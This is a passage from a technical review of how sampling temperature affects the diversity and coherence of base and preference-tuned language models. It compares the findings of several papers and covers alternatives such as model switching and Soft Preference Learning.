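| Ten-sentence texts that end away from the usual account, if none return | 18% | 74% |
| The same, with returns | 2.4% | 16% |

Without returns, doubling the temperature would send most texts somewhere new. With them, about five in six still end with the usual account.

Mohammadi's experiment is limited. He gives one worked example, doesn't report how often the model returns to its usual answer, and tested nothing above T = 1, where this tendency might weaken. However, the chat model received the Grace Hopper prompt without a template, so the template can't be the only cause of this behaviour.

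A prompt about a historical figure also leaves the model less freedom than a prompt for a story. Meta's paper on Llama 2 (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reported that raising the temperature of the RLHF model varied its answers to creative prompts but not to factual ones. So the pull toward similar answers is probably weaker in fiction than the Grace Hopper example suggests.

Invented content can still be very uniform at T = 1. When Mohammadi asked for 100 imaginary customers, the chat model made nearly all of them women and every one aged between 28 and 35. The base model's customers ranged from under 10 to nearly 70, although about 80% were men.

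### Why the results differ

The starting temperature probably explains most of the disagreement. Going from T = 0.1 to T = 1 removes sharpening added by the sampler, while going from 1 to 1.5 flattens the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two ideas. The chance that two answers contain different ideas is practically zero at T = 0.1, 18% at T = 1 and 30% at T = 1.5. Janiak and colleagues saw diversity roughly triple in the first range, while Zhang, Wang and Soh saw coverage rise by at most three quarters in the second.

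How much diversity a higher temperature appears to restore also depends on the measure. Part of the gain Janiak and colleagues report is only in wording, since their fine-tuned model's n-gram score rose from 0.20 to 0.68. Counts of distinct answers are harder to raise, and the word-list score doesn't compare repeated answers.

Models also differ in how concentrated their output distributions are initially, which may be why the higher temperature helped Qwen2.5 less than Llama 3.1. This could also explain why larger models responded less in the word task, but differences in settings and training make it hard to tell.

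Raising the temperature seems to diversify content most on open questions with short answers, because the first word or two usually determines the answer. For example, sampling "Glacier" instead of "Yellowstone" gives a different park. In a story, the important choices are spread over hundreds of tokens, and later text can return to the familiar plot, so the same rise in temperature may do little more than change the wording.

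## The temperature at which text stops making sense

At a high enough temperature, any language model produces gibberish, because ordinary sampling approaches a uniform draw from the whole vocabulary. Text often breaks down long before that limit, somewhere between T = 1 and T = 2, though the exact point depends on the model, the task, the length of the answer and any truncation of the token distribution. Offsetting the effect of a strong reward can take a temperature of 10 or more, so a tuned model's text may become unreadable before its lost variety returns.

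### How rare errors become common

At most points in a text, only a few next tokens make sense, while 100,000 or more don't. At T = 1, the nonsensical tokens are each so unlikely that even their combined probability is small. A higher temperature makes all of them more likely.

Suppose there is one good token and $N$ invalid tokens, each with a score $g$ below the good one's. The odds of drawing an invalid token rather than the good one are

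$$N e^{-g/T}$$

Raising the temperature shrinks the gap but leaves $N$ unchanged. With a gap of 18, the good token is 66 million times as likely as any particular invalid token at T = 1, but only 8,100 times as likely at T = 2. If there are 100,000 invalid tokens, at T = 2 the sampler is about 12 times as likely to pick one of them as the good token. The table also includes a gap of 24, which could result from tuning that made the model more confident.

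| | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 18: chance of an invalid token | 0.15% | 38% | 92.5% |
| Gap of 18: 200-token answers without one | 74% | almost none | almost none |
| Gap of 24: chance of an invalid token | 0.0004% | 1.1% | 38% |
| Gap of 24: 200-token answers without one | 99.9% | 11% | almost none |

At an error rate of 1.1% per token, only about one 200-token answer in nine has no invalid tokens. Longer answers have more chances for an error, so a temperature that works for naming a national park can be too high for a long story. With a gap of 24, half of all 20-token answers contain no invalid tokens at T = 1.62. That temperature falls to 1.40 for 200-token answers and 1.23 for 2,000-token answers.

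One bad token doesn't necessarily ruin an answer. A reader can overlook it, and when Mohammadi inserted an unexpected word, a Llama 2 chat model returned to one of its usual answers. But Yang and colleagues found that a model's next-token choices widen after random text, so bad tokens can also lead to more bad tokens.

The calculation also assumes that every invalid token ranks below the good one. But Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and found that valid tokens do not reliably rank above invalid ones. The long tail of unlikely tokens contains both kinds, so neither temperature nor truncation can cleanly separate them.

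### Coverage can rise and then fall

Verine and colleagues prove a related limit for complete texts. Precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible, can't exceed

$$\frac{|S|}{V^L}\; e^{ZL/T}$$

Here $V^L$ is the number of possible texts of $L$ tokens, $|S|$ is the number of plausible ones, and $Z$ is the largest gap between any two token scores. The first factor is tiny because grammar and meaning rule out nearly every sequence. The second factor limits how strongly the model can favour plausible texts, and it shrinks towards 1 as the temperature rises. Recall, the share of plausible texts that the model covers, has the same limit times a constant.

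For a single token with a gap of 18, the limit on precision at T = 2 is 8.1%, close to the true value of 7.5%. In a real model, $Z$ is the most extreme gap at any position, so the limit is usually too loose to predict the temperature at which text stops making sense.

As temperature rises, coverage may still improve before it falls. Verine and colleagues analyse a hypothetical model that is correct except at two positions. At one position it favours some valid tokens over others, and at the other it gives 15% of its probability to invalid tokens. Raising the temperature evens out the valid tokens but also makes invalid ones more likely. With 20 valid tokens in a vocabulary of 100, the probability of an invalid token at the second position rises from 15% to 46% at T = 2. Recall typically rises to a peak, then declines and settles below its value at T = 1. A vocabulary much larger than the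 set of valid tokens is one condition that guarantees the eventual decline.

Real vocabularies seem to meet that condition. Verine and colleagues counted how many tokens make up 90% of a strong Llama model's next-token probability. They found that it took 0.03% of the vocabulary (roughly 40 tokens) for programming contests and 3.9% (roughly 5,000 tokens) for stories. Covering 99% of the probability took 8% and 25% of the vocabulary, respectively, though some of those extra tokens are probably invalid. Because stories have more options for the next token, raising the temperature should be able to add more variety to them than to code.

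The measured gains in recall were small. Verine and colleagues trained a model to write two-digit multiplications, deliberately making some leading digits rare in the training data. As temperature increased, the model's recall rose and eventually fell to zero. On stories and programming contests, recall improved little or not at all before it declined.

Raising the temperature appeared to help OLMo-1B, a small model fine-tuned to write short programs for maths problems. Its recall rose from 37% at T = 1 to a peak of 47% at T = 1.6. But the recall score for code is the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts minus the share solved in a single attempt. The score rose only because success on a single attempt fell by more, from 42% to 20%, than the share solved at least once, which must have fallen from about 79% to 67%.

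OLMo-1B had no preference tuning in this experiment, so the result shows how temperature damages code in general but is only weak evidence about tuned models.

### Measured thresholds

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison by model size. It covers 12 tuned models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with top-p at 90%. The small models had 1 to 4 billion parameters, the medium ones 6 to 13 billion and the large ones 40 to 80 billion.

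Instruction following barely changed up to T = 1. It then dropped abruptly between 1.0 and 1.3 for small models and between 1.3 and 1.6 for medium ones. Large models had a milder drop between 1.6 and 1.9. The tested temperatures were 0.3 apart, so each drop could have occurred anywhere within its range.

The threshold also varied by task. Summaries by medium models got sharply worse only at about T = 1.7, and those by large models showed no clear drop. Translation had the largest relative swings, and its best temperature was close to zero. A language-model judge scored stories by medium and large models highest at T = 1.3, and their scores declined at about T = 1.7. Small models' stories already got much worse at T = 1.

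Top-p probably raised these thresholds and made the drops more sudden. In the example with a gap of 24, top-p at 90% removes every invalid token until T = 1.75, where their combined probability passes 10%. By T = 1.77, only about 4% of 200-token answers contain no invalid tokens. In a real answer the gap varies from position to position, so the decline would be more gradual.

Li and colleagues report that changing top-p hardly affected the shape of the curves, except for creativity. But in those runs they also sampled from only the five most likely tokens at each step, which excluded nearly all of the vocabulary even with top-p off. The thresholds may therefore be lower for sampling without truncation.

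The paper is inconsistent about what happens to large models above T = 2. One passage reports no evidence of a specific breaking point, while the conclusion places one somewhere above 2.

Other work on tuned models gives broadly similar figures. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports erratic and nonsensical responses above T = 1.8 in a simulated market for nappies. Janus found text-davinci-002 incoherent at 1.9. Baldelli and colleagues asked chat models for random numbers, and most of the models gave far fewer valid answers above 1.5.

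Accuracy can decline well before text becomes unreadable. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanical engineering tasks. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the success rate of the 14-billion-parameter model ministral-3 fell from 54% to 42%, while two Gemma 4 models barely changed. Temperature affects accuracy less on multiple-choice questions. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, found no significant change in nine models' scores on such questions over the same range.

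Several researchers have compared the breakdown to a phase transition, such as ice melting. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, sorts generated texts into solid, critical and gas-like states by how quickly the correlation between words fades as the words get farther apart. Guo (2026), in *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, treats tokens like magnetic spins on a chain and also reports a sharp change near a characteristic temperature.

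The change may not need any such collective effect. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) measured how fast the distribution of ten-token outputs changes as temperature rises. For one prompt, the tiny base model Pythia 70M switched from repeating a fixed output to producing varied, sensible text at about T = 0.02, and then to producing random text at about T = 0.5. Other prompts had transitions near T = 1, far below it, or both.

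Arnold and colleagues suggest that the upper change is better described as a crossover than a true phase transition. They saw a similar change in a simple model that draws words by overall frequency and ignores context. This fits the invalid-token calculation, in which a large number of unlikely options is enough to produce a sharp rise in errors.

### Base models against tuned models

If tuning widens the gap between good and invalid tokens from 18 to 24, the tuned model should reach any given error rate at a temperature one third higher. *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) provides the best test of this prediction. It compares base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Granite and Mixtral families with their released instruction-tuned versions. Mikhaylovskiy varied the temperature in steps of 0.1 and, at each step, generated 40 to 50 texts of at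 least 24,000 tokens without truncation.

The test relies on Zipf's law, the tendency in human writing for a word's frequency to be roughly inversely proportional to its rank. At low temperatures the models repeat themselves, and at high ones they produce gibberish, so their word frequencies usually fit the law best in between. The best fit came between T = 1.0 and 1.2 for most base models, and between 1.3 and 1.5 for the Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

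Tuning moved the best fit to a higher temperature in every model. The shift was large for Qwen2.5 but small for Llama, Granite and Mixtral. Mikhaylovskiy attributes the shift to the narrower distributions that tuning produces, which agrees with the prediction.

But this test is indirect, since Mikhaylovskiy notes that gibberish from smaller models can have the same statistics as natural text. On a second measure, based on how quickly new tokens appear, the shift for the 3-billion-parameter Llama was to a lower temperature. Each text also began from a single random token, which is not how people use a chat model. The evidence supports the direction of the shift but doesn't give a threshold for readable answers.

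Among the base models, the best temperature did not depend on size. Mikhaylovskiy conjectures that tuning shifts it more in larger Qwen models. If so, the larger models in Li and colleagues' experiment may have tolerated higher temperatures partly because tuning had narrowed their output more. Springer and colleagues found that larger models lose more variety in tuning, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has run the same readability test on base and tuned models of several sizes.

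Models vary a great deal, and tuning doesn't guarantee a wide range of safe temperatures. Among the models that Verine and colleagues tested on programming contests, only an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from running its code kept the same precision as temperature changed. They sampled another 8-billion-parameter Llama, fine-tuned on a public set of instructions called Alpaca, at T = 0.5 because its outputs tended to degenerate at T = 1.

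A higher breaking point helps only if raising the temperature makes good alternatives likely again before it makes errors likely. Suppose the base model has a second good token that scores 2 below the first, and 100,000 invalid tokens that score 18 below the first. Tuning pushes the invalid tokens to 24 below. The temperature that restores the original ratio between the two good tokens depends on how tuning changed the second token's score relative to the first.

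| Second good token after tuning | Temperature that restores the ratio | Chance of an invalid token |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 below the first | 1.33 | 0.13% |
| 4 below | 2 | 35% |
| 7 below | 3.5 | 99% |

In the first row, tuning only sharpened the distribution, so a higher temperature recovers the base model, including its low error rate. In the other rows, tuning widened the gap to the good alternative by a larger factor than the gap to the errors. In those rows, the tuned model stays readable at higher temperatures than its base model, but it breaks down before the alternative regains its old share.

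### Conversations between models

Errors can spread further when models read one another's text. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk for 200 rounds without a set topic. They tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4 at five temperatures from 0 to 2 and ran three conversations per model at each temperature.

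One study embedded each block of ten rounds and measured its distance from the first block of the same conversation and from the matching blocks of the other conversations. At T = 2, vocabulary grew enormously in two of the models, while both distances fell almost to zero.

| | Phi-4, T = 0 | Phi-4, T = 2 | GPT-4-mini, T = 0 | GPT-4-mini, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, relative to T = 0 | 1 | 36 | 1 | 21 |
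| Distance from opening rounds | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Distance between conversations | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The transcripts may explain the low distances. By the second round at T = 2, Phi-4 was already producing a jumble of names, code fragments and unrelated words. Two long stretches of such text probably have similar embeddings because both are close to random samples from the same vocabulary. The low distances would then mean that the conversations were equally incoherent, not that they were about the same topic. DeepSeek-V3 stayed more coherent, and its text in round 187 was strange but still had recognisable phrases.

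Kong and colleagues warn against concluding that a higher temperature generally reduces diversity of meaning. Conversations usually moved furthest from their starting point at intermediate temperatures. The distance between conversations was also well above zero at T = 0, where sampling is not random, because the speakers had different names in each run and the conversations developed from there. Still, no temperature raised either distance significantly above its level at the default of 0.9.

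The experiment included no base models, and it used long conversations, which give errors far more chances to accumulate than single answers do. Its results are therefore better evidence about how to measure a breakdown than about the temperature at which one starts. For Phi-4, T = 2 would be the most diverse setting by vocabulary count but the least diverse by embedding distance.

### Limits set by commercial interfaces

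Users of commercial models can raise the temperature only as far as the provider allows. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) gives a range of 0 to 2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and 0 to 1 for Claude 4 Sonnet. In 2026 Kong and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at T = 2. Limits differ by model, and providers can change them with each release.

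A temperature cap of 1 rules out the remedy. Many tuned models begin to break down at temperatures that a cap of 2 allows, so coherence limits them before the cap does. The cap matters more for models whose output is still readable at T = 2, such as some of the large ones that Li and colleagues tested. People who run a model from downloaded weights can set any temperature.

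## Quality and diversity compared before and after tuning

Raising the temperature makes a tuned model's answers more varied but eventually worse. A fair comparison with the base model therefore has to measure which model's answers are more varied at the same quality, with any temperature allowed for each.

Comparing one setting of each model can't answer that. In a pilot experiment, Wang and colleagues gave open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. They drew ten answers to each request, counted the distinct ones with the classifier from *NoveltyBench*, and scored quality with a reward model.

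| | Distinct answers out of 10 | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Tuned model | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model's answers are more varied, but the tuned model's are better. If a higher temperature gave the tuned model eight distinct answers with a score of 5, there would be little reason to use the base model. If the tuned model's score fell to 1 before it reached eight distinct answers, the base model would still be useful. The base model might also write better answers at a lower temperature.

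Much of the base model's variety in such tests has little value. When asked to describe a dystopian food named Soylent Bugs, the model wrote about a space elevator in one answer and produced a string of messages about a school writing project in another.

### Scoring a whole curve

A temperature sweep gives each model a curve of diversity against quality. Wang and colleagues paired 11 measures of diversity with two of quality, which makes 22 plots. To average over the plots, they rescaled each one to a unit square. Quality runs from the base model's score at T = 1 to the tuned model's score at T = 1. Diversity runs from the tuned model's level at T = 1 to the highest value the measure allows. They discarded points outside the square.

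*Coverage* is the area under a method's curve, which equals the curve's average height because the square is one unit wide. A Coverage of 0.1 means that, averaged over the full quality range, the method closes a tenth of the gap between the tuned model's ordinary diversity and the maximum.

The tuned model at T = 1 is in the bottom right corner of the square, and the base model at T = 1 is on the left edge, about three quarters of the way up if placed by the pilot's count of distinct answers. A single point has no area at any height, so the base model has Coverage above zero only if some other temperature gives it better answers than T = 1 does.

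To compare the methods directly, Wang and colleagues pooled the points from every method and kept those that no other point beat on both quality and diversity. These points form a joint frontier, and a method's *Dominance* is the share of it that the method supplies. Each point accounts for the stretch halfway to its neighbours, and the score is the harmonic mean of the shares measured along the two axes. A method with only one setting can supply very little of the frontier, even if that setting is good.

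### Where each model's curve is higher

Changing the temperature gave the tuned model much higher Coverage than the base model on measures of variety in wording (0.269 versus 0.098), but only slightly higher Coverage on measures of variety in meaning (0.104 versus 0.098).

Even the lead in wording is partly an artefact. The tuned model supplied 49% of the joint frontier for wording, which Wang and colleagues attribute to high temperatures producing long, poor texts that inflate the scores. Such texts can still fall inside the square because its left edge is the base model's very low quality.

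The averages for meaning also hide differences between tasks. The last column of the table is for a method that switches between the two models.

| Coverage on measures of meaning | Base, temperature varied | Tuned, temperature varied | Switching between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short open questions (*NoveltyBench*) | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.452 |
| Real chat requests (WildChat) | 0.000 | 0.077 | 0.454 |
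| Story continuations | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.174 |
| Average | 0.098 | 0.104 | 0.360 |

The base model scored slightly higher than the tuned model on short questions and higher by a wider margin on stories. On chat requests it scored zero, so changing its temperature evidently never made its answers both better than usual and more varied than the tuned model's.

Two models can have the same Coverage but very different curves. For example, a curve with a height of 0.5 over the worst fifth of the quality range and zero elsewhere has a Coverage of 0.1, and a curve with a height of 0.125 over the best four fifths and zero elsewhere has the same Coverage. The base and tuned models probably differ in roughly this way.

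Only the tuned model can produce answers near its ordinary quality, because the base model's answers are too poor. The base model is probably far more varied than the tuned model when both are compared at the base model's quality. If the tuned model's curve on chat requests rose in a straight line to the base model's level of variety, its Coverage would be about 0.37, but it was 0.077. The comparison is rough because 0.37 uses the count of distinct answers and 0.077 averages several measures, but the difference is large.

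The Dominance scores also suggest that the curves cross. With switching and the other methods included, the tuned model supplied 29% of the joint frontier for meaning and the base model 16%. If the tuned model's curve were higher everywhere on every measure, the base model would supply none. The averages don't show at what quality the curves cross.

### Judging quality by the tuned model's own probabilities

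One of the two quality measures was the perplexity of each text under the tuned model. An answer scores well if the tuned model would have been likely to write it, which gives the tuned model an advantage over the base model.

The measure also penalizes some kinds of variety. In the holiday-city example from the first section, "Paris" had a probability of 80% and "Lima" had 4%, so their perplexities are 1.25 and 25, even though Lima may be just as good a destination.

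Rescaling changes the effect of this bias because the base model's perplexity sets the bottom of the scale. If that perplexity is very high, moderately unusual text looks nearly perfect. When asked to name a reputed job, the tuned model chose data scientist seven times out of ten and pilot the other three, with a perplexity of 1.5. The base model's perplexity was 17.5, and one of its answers was an anecdote about an actress looking for a man for her film. Switching between the models gave a perplexity of 3.7, which would keep 86% of the quality range on a scale from 17.5 (worst) to 1.5 (best).

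Perplexity therefore understates the quality of the base model's text and overstates the quality of text that falls between the two models, including text from a tuned model at a moderately raised temperature. The other quality measure, the reward model, is probably biased towards tuned models too. Even with both advantages, the tuned model only matched the base model on variety of meaning.

### Switching between the two models

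Adjusting temperature alone doesn't make either model's answers both nearly as good as the tuned model's and much more varied. But Wang and colleagues reached part of this range of quality and diversity by having the two models write each answer together.

A simple rule determines which model supplies the next word. In the version that worked best, the tuned model handles punctuation and formatting. For other words, the base model supplies the word if the probability of its top token is below a threshold, and otherwise the tuned model does. The tuned model always supplies the first token, and an answer can end only when the tuned model's top prediction is to end it. Both models normally sample at T = 1 with top-p at 90%. Raising the threshold gives more of the text to the base model, so the threshold replaces temperature as the control.

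Switching between the two models adds variety without flattening either distribution. Each token comes from one model at its ordinary temperature, so the long tail of nonsensical tokens doesn't gain probability as it would at a high temperature.

Where the base model takes over seems to matter. An earlier method called Nudging does nearly the opposite, bringing in the tuned model where the base model is uncertain. Its average Coverage for meaning was 0.247, compared with 0.360 for the best switching rule. A base model is often uncertain because several continuations are reasonable, and its choice among them can change the content. With the best rule, the base model contributed most near the start of an answer, where Yang and colleagues often found the widest gap between base and tuned models.

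But having a base model matters more than the details of the rule. On short questions, choosing between the models at random gave a Coverage for meaning of 0.409, not far below the best rule's 0.452 and more than three times what the tuned model reached by changing the temperature. That score is hard to attribute to wording alone, although Wang and colleagues describe the gains from random switching as limited to wording. Random switching did not, however, supply any of the joint frontier on semantic entropy.

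Switching between two tuned Llama models gave a semantic Coverage of only 0.006, so the variety comes from the base model's distribution rather than from switching itself.

Wang and colleagues also merged the two models' next-token distributions, which resembles the averaging that Lee and colleagues describe as a way to weaken the reward. The best method that combined the models without switching between them supplied only 1.5% of the joint frontier. Wang and colleagues report no Coverage for these methods, presumably because each had a single setting, so the 1.5% share is weak evidence against averaging with an adjustable weight.

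Switching had its smallest advantage on stories. Its Coverage for meaning was 0.174, below Nudging's 0.194, and it supplied less of the joint frontier than either model alone. It outperformed all the baselines on overall Coverage but not on Dominance, although Wang and colleagues say that it again outperformed them all.

They argue that ordinary measures handle long stories badly because an embedding compresses a whole plot into one vector. They therefore added two measures of story structure. One compares how far into each story the turning points come, and the other compares how emotional intensity rises and falls. Switching gave more variety than the tuned model on both measures at similar perplexity. A weakness of these measures is that they would count two stories with the same plot as different if the stories were told at a different pace.

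### What human raters preferred

Four computer science students compared switching with the tuned model by rating answers to 20 short questions and 20 chat requests, with three answers from each method. Wang and colleagues chose settings that gave the two methods similar automatic quality scores, 5.93 for the tuned model and 5.85 for switching.

| | Short open questions | Real chat requests |
|---|---|---|
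| Quality from 1 to 5, tuned model | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Quality from 1 to 5, switching | 4.04 | 3.83 |
| Switching judged more varied overall | 79.0% | 63.9% |
| Switching judged more varied in content | 77.1% | 58.4% |

The raters preferred switching for both quality and variety. The paper reports switching's advantage in quality as 42.8%, but that figure matches only the result for short questions. On chat requests, the advantage was 11%.

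Matching the scores seems to have required sampling from the tuned model at a high temperature. The model had scored 7.62 at T = 1 in the pilot, and its temperature was 1.45 in one example from the human ratings. The task in that example was to write an email from a 74-year-old in Corfu asking her boyfriend in Munich to visit. Two of its three emails began fluently and ended in gibberish. The raters gave the tuned model's emails 4.5, 2.8 and 3.5, and gave the ones written by switching 4.8, 4.3 and 4.3.

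People therefore saw a clear difference in quality where the automatic scores showed almost none. If those scores generally overestimate the quality of tuned models at high temperature, the tuned model's true curve is lower than its Coverage indicates.

The study was small, and the raters agreed closely about quality but only weakly about diversity. They saw no answers from the base model or from the tuned model at T = 1. The ratings are good evidence that switching adds variety better than a high temperature does, but they don't show whether people would prefer switching to the tuned model's ordinary answers.

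### Flattening whole answers through training

Some of the damage comes from the sampler, which flattens one token at a time. Slocum and colleagues tested an alternative that flattens the distribution over complete answers during training. It starts from the fact that the KL penalty in preference tuning consists of two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

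The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the tuned model writes answers that the starting model finds unlikely. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the tuned model's answers are varied. Ordinary preference tuning gives both the same weight, $\beta$. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

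The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{\,r(y)/\alpha} \;=\; \left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}$$

The expression in brackets is the ordinary tuned model, so the new model is that model with a whole-sequence temperature of $\alpha/\beta$. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the temperature is 2.

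Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral 7B with whole-sequence temperatures from 1 to 11 and compared them with an ordinary DPO model sampled at different temperatures. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted quality against diversity. They measured quality by win rate on a chatbot benchmark, a reward-model score and cross-entropy under the starting model. They measured diversity by embedding distance and a language model's ratings of logical disagreement and variety of content.

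Soft Preference Learning gave a better curve than ordinary temperature on all nine plots. On six, it beat every sampling method, including those that combine a high temperature with truncation. Truncation can therefore recover part of what ordinary temperature loses.

The researchers ended each temperature sweep at the point above which the text was almost always incoherent. That limit was T = 1.5 without truncation, 1.7 with top-p at 90%, 2.5 with sampling from the top 180 tokens, and 4 with min-p at 10%. Min-p allows the highest temperature, but its output at T = 4 isn't necessarily more varied than untruncated output at T = 1.5.

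The judge's rating for variety of content stopped rising before the end of the temperature sweeps and fell at the highest temperatures, while embedding distance and logical disagreement kept rising. Those two measures would therefore give higher diversity scores at temperatures where the text is becoming incoherent.

The models trained with Soft Preference Learning never produced mostly nonsense, even at a whole-sequence temperature of 11. The formula alone can't explain this, since a high whole-sequence temperature can also make most of the output garbled if there are enough possible garbled answers. The likely reason is that the training data contained only pairs of mostly readable answers, so nothing in training raised the probability of gibberish. The method probably works better in practice than exact whole-sequence temperature would.

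This comparison didn't include a base model, and training started from a version of Mistral that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. The comparison therefore shows that ordinary temperature sampling doesn't produce all the variety a preference-tuned model can, but it doesn't show how close the better curve comes to a base model's.

### Repeated attempts at maths problems

Maths problems provide a simpler test of the trade-off, because gibberish counts as a failure and a new approach counts only if it leads to the right answer. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

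$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With 128 attempts, raising the success rate per attempt, $p$, from 1% to 2% on a hard problem raises the chance of solving it at least once from 72% to 92%. Lowering $p$ from 60% to 40% on an easy problem makes almost no difference to that chance. A setting with a lower average $p$ can therefore solve more problems overall if it raises $p$ on the hard ones.

Slocum and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 200 from MATH, a harder set. DPO at T = 1 did best on the easy and medium problems. On the hard problems, raising the ordinary sampling temperature and using Soft Preference Learning both overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

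With 128 attempts at the hard school problems, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO at T = 1 by 10% and DPO at a raised temperature by 4%. Raising the temperature therefore closed more than half of the gap, which is one of the better results for temperature. Part of the benefit comes from avoiding duplicates, since 30% to 40% of DPO's 128 final solutions repeated earlier ones.

The useful range of temperatures was narrow, however. At T = 1.2, DPO did poorly in nearly every test, while the model trained for a whole-sequence temperature of 1.2 did fairly well in all of them. Maths leaves less room for random errors than a story does, because one wrong digit can ruin a solution.

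### Selecting or requesting a varied set

A user who wants several different answers doesn't have to sample them independently. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* draws a large pool of answers and then picks a small set whose members are both likely and unlike one another. For two answers with quality scores $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, and embeddings with cosine similarity $c$, the probability of choosing the pair is proportional to

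$$\kappa_1 \kappa_2 (1 - c^2)$$

A pair of answers with a similarity of 0.5 is nearly eight times as likely to be chosen as a pair of equal quality with a similarity of 0.95. Two identical answers are never chosen together. The chance of choosing a larger set likewise depends on the volume that its embeddings span.

This method extended the quality-diversity frontier on open-ended text. On GSM8K it made the solutions more varied but changed the chance that at least one was correct by no more than 0.01. The paper reports that embeddings separate correct from incorrect reasoning only weakly, so solutions can be far apart in embedding space without one being more likely to be right. The method also chooses only from answers already in the pool, so it can't supply a good alternative that the tuned model almost never generates.

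Changing the prompt can bring out answers that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. In their paper on verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. They argue that a tuned model's most typical reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke, but when asked for a distribution of jokes, it typically gives a range like the distribution it learned in pretraining.

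On creative writing, this prompt increased diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times compared with asking directly, and it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. More capable models tended to benefit more. The prompt can also ask for answers with a probability below some threshold, so users can adjust diversity without changing the temperature.

As with dropping the chat template, only the prompt changes, so the tuned model must still be able to produce most of the base model's variety. Repeating a direct request brings out little of it, and raising the temperature flattens the probabilities only for that same request.

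Some of the gain comes from having earlier answers in the context. A model writing a list can use them to avoid repeating itself, as the tuned models did in West and Potts's lists of random numbers. Separate samples are generated without them. This makes a list useful for brainstorming, but its variety isn't evidence that the model would give equally varied answers to ten people who each asked once.
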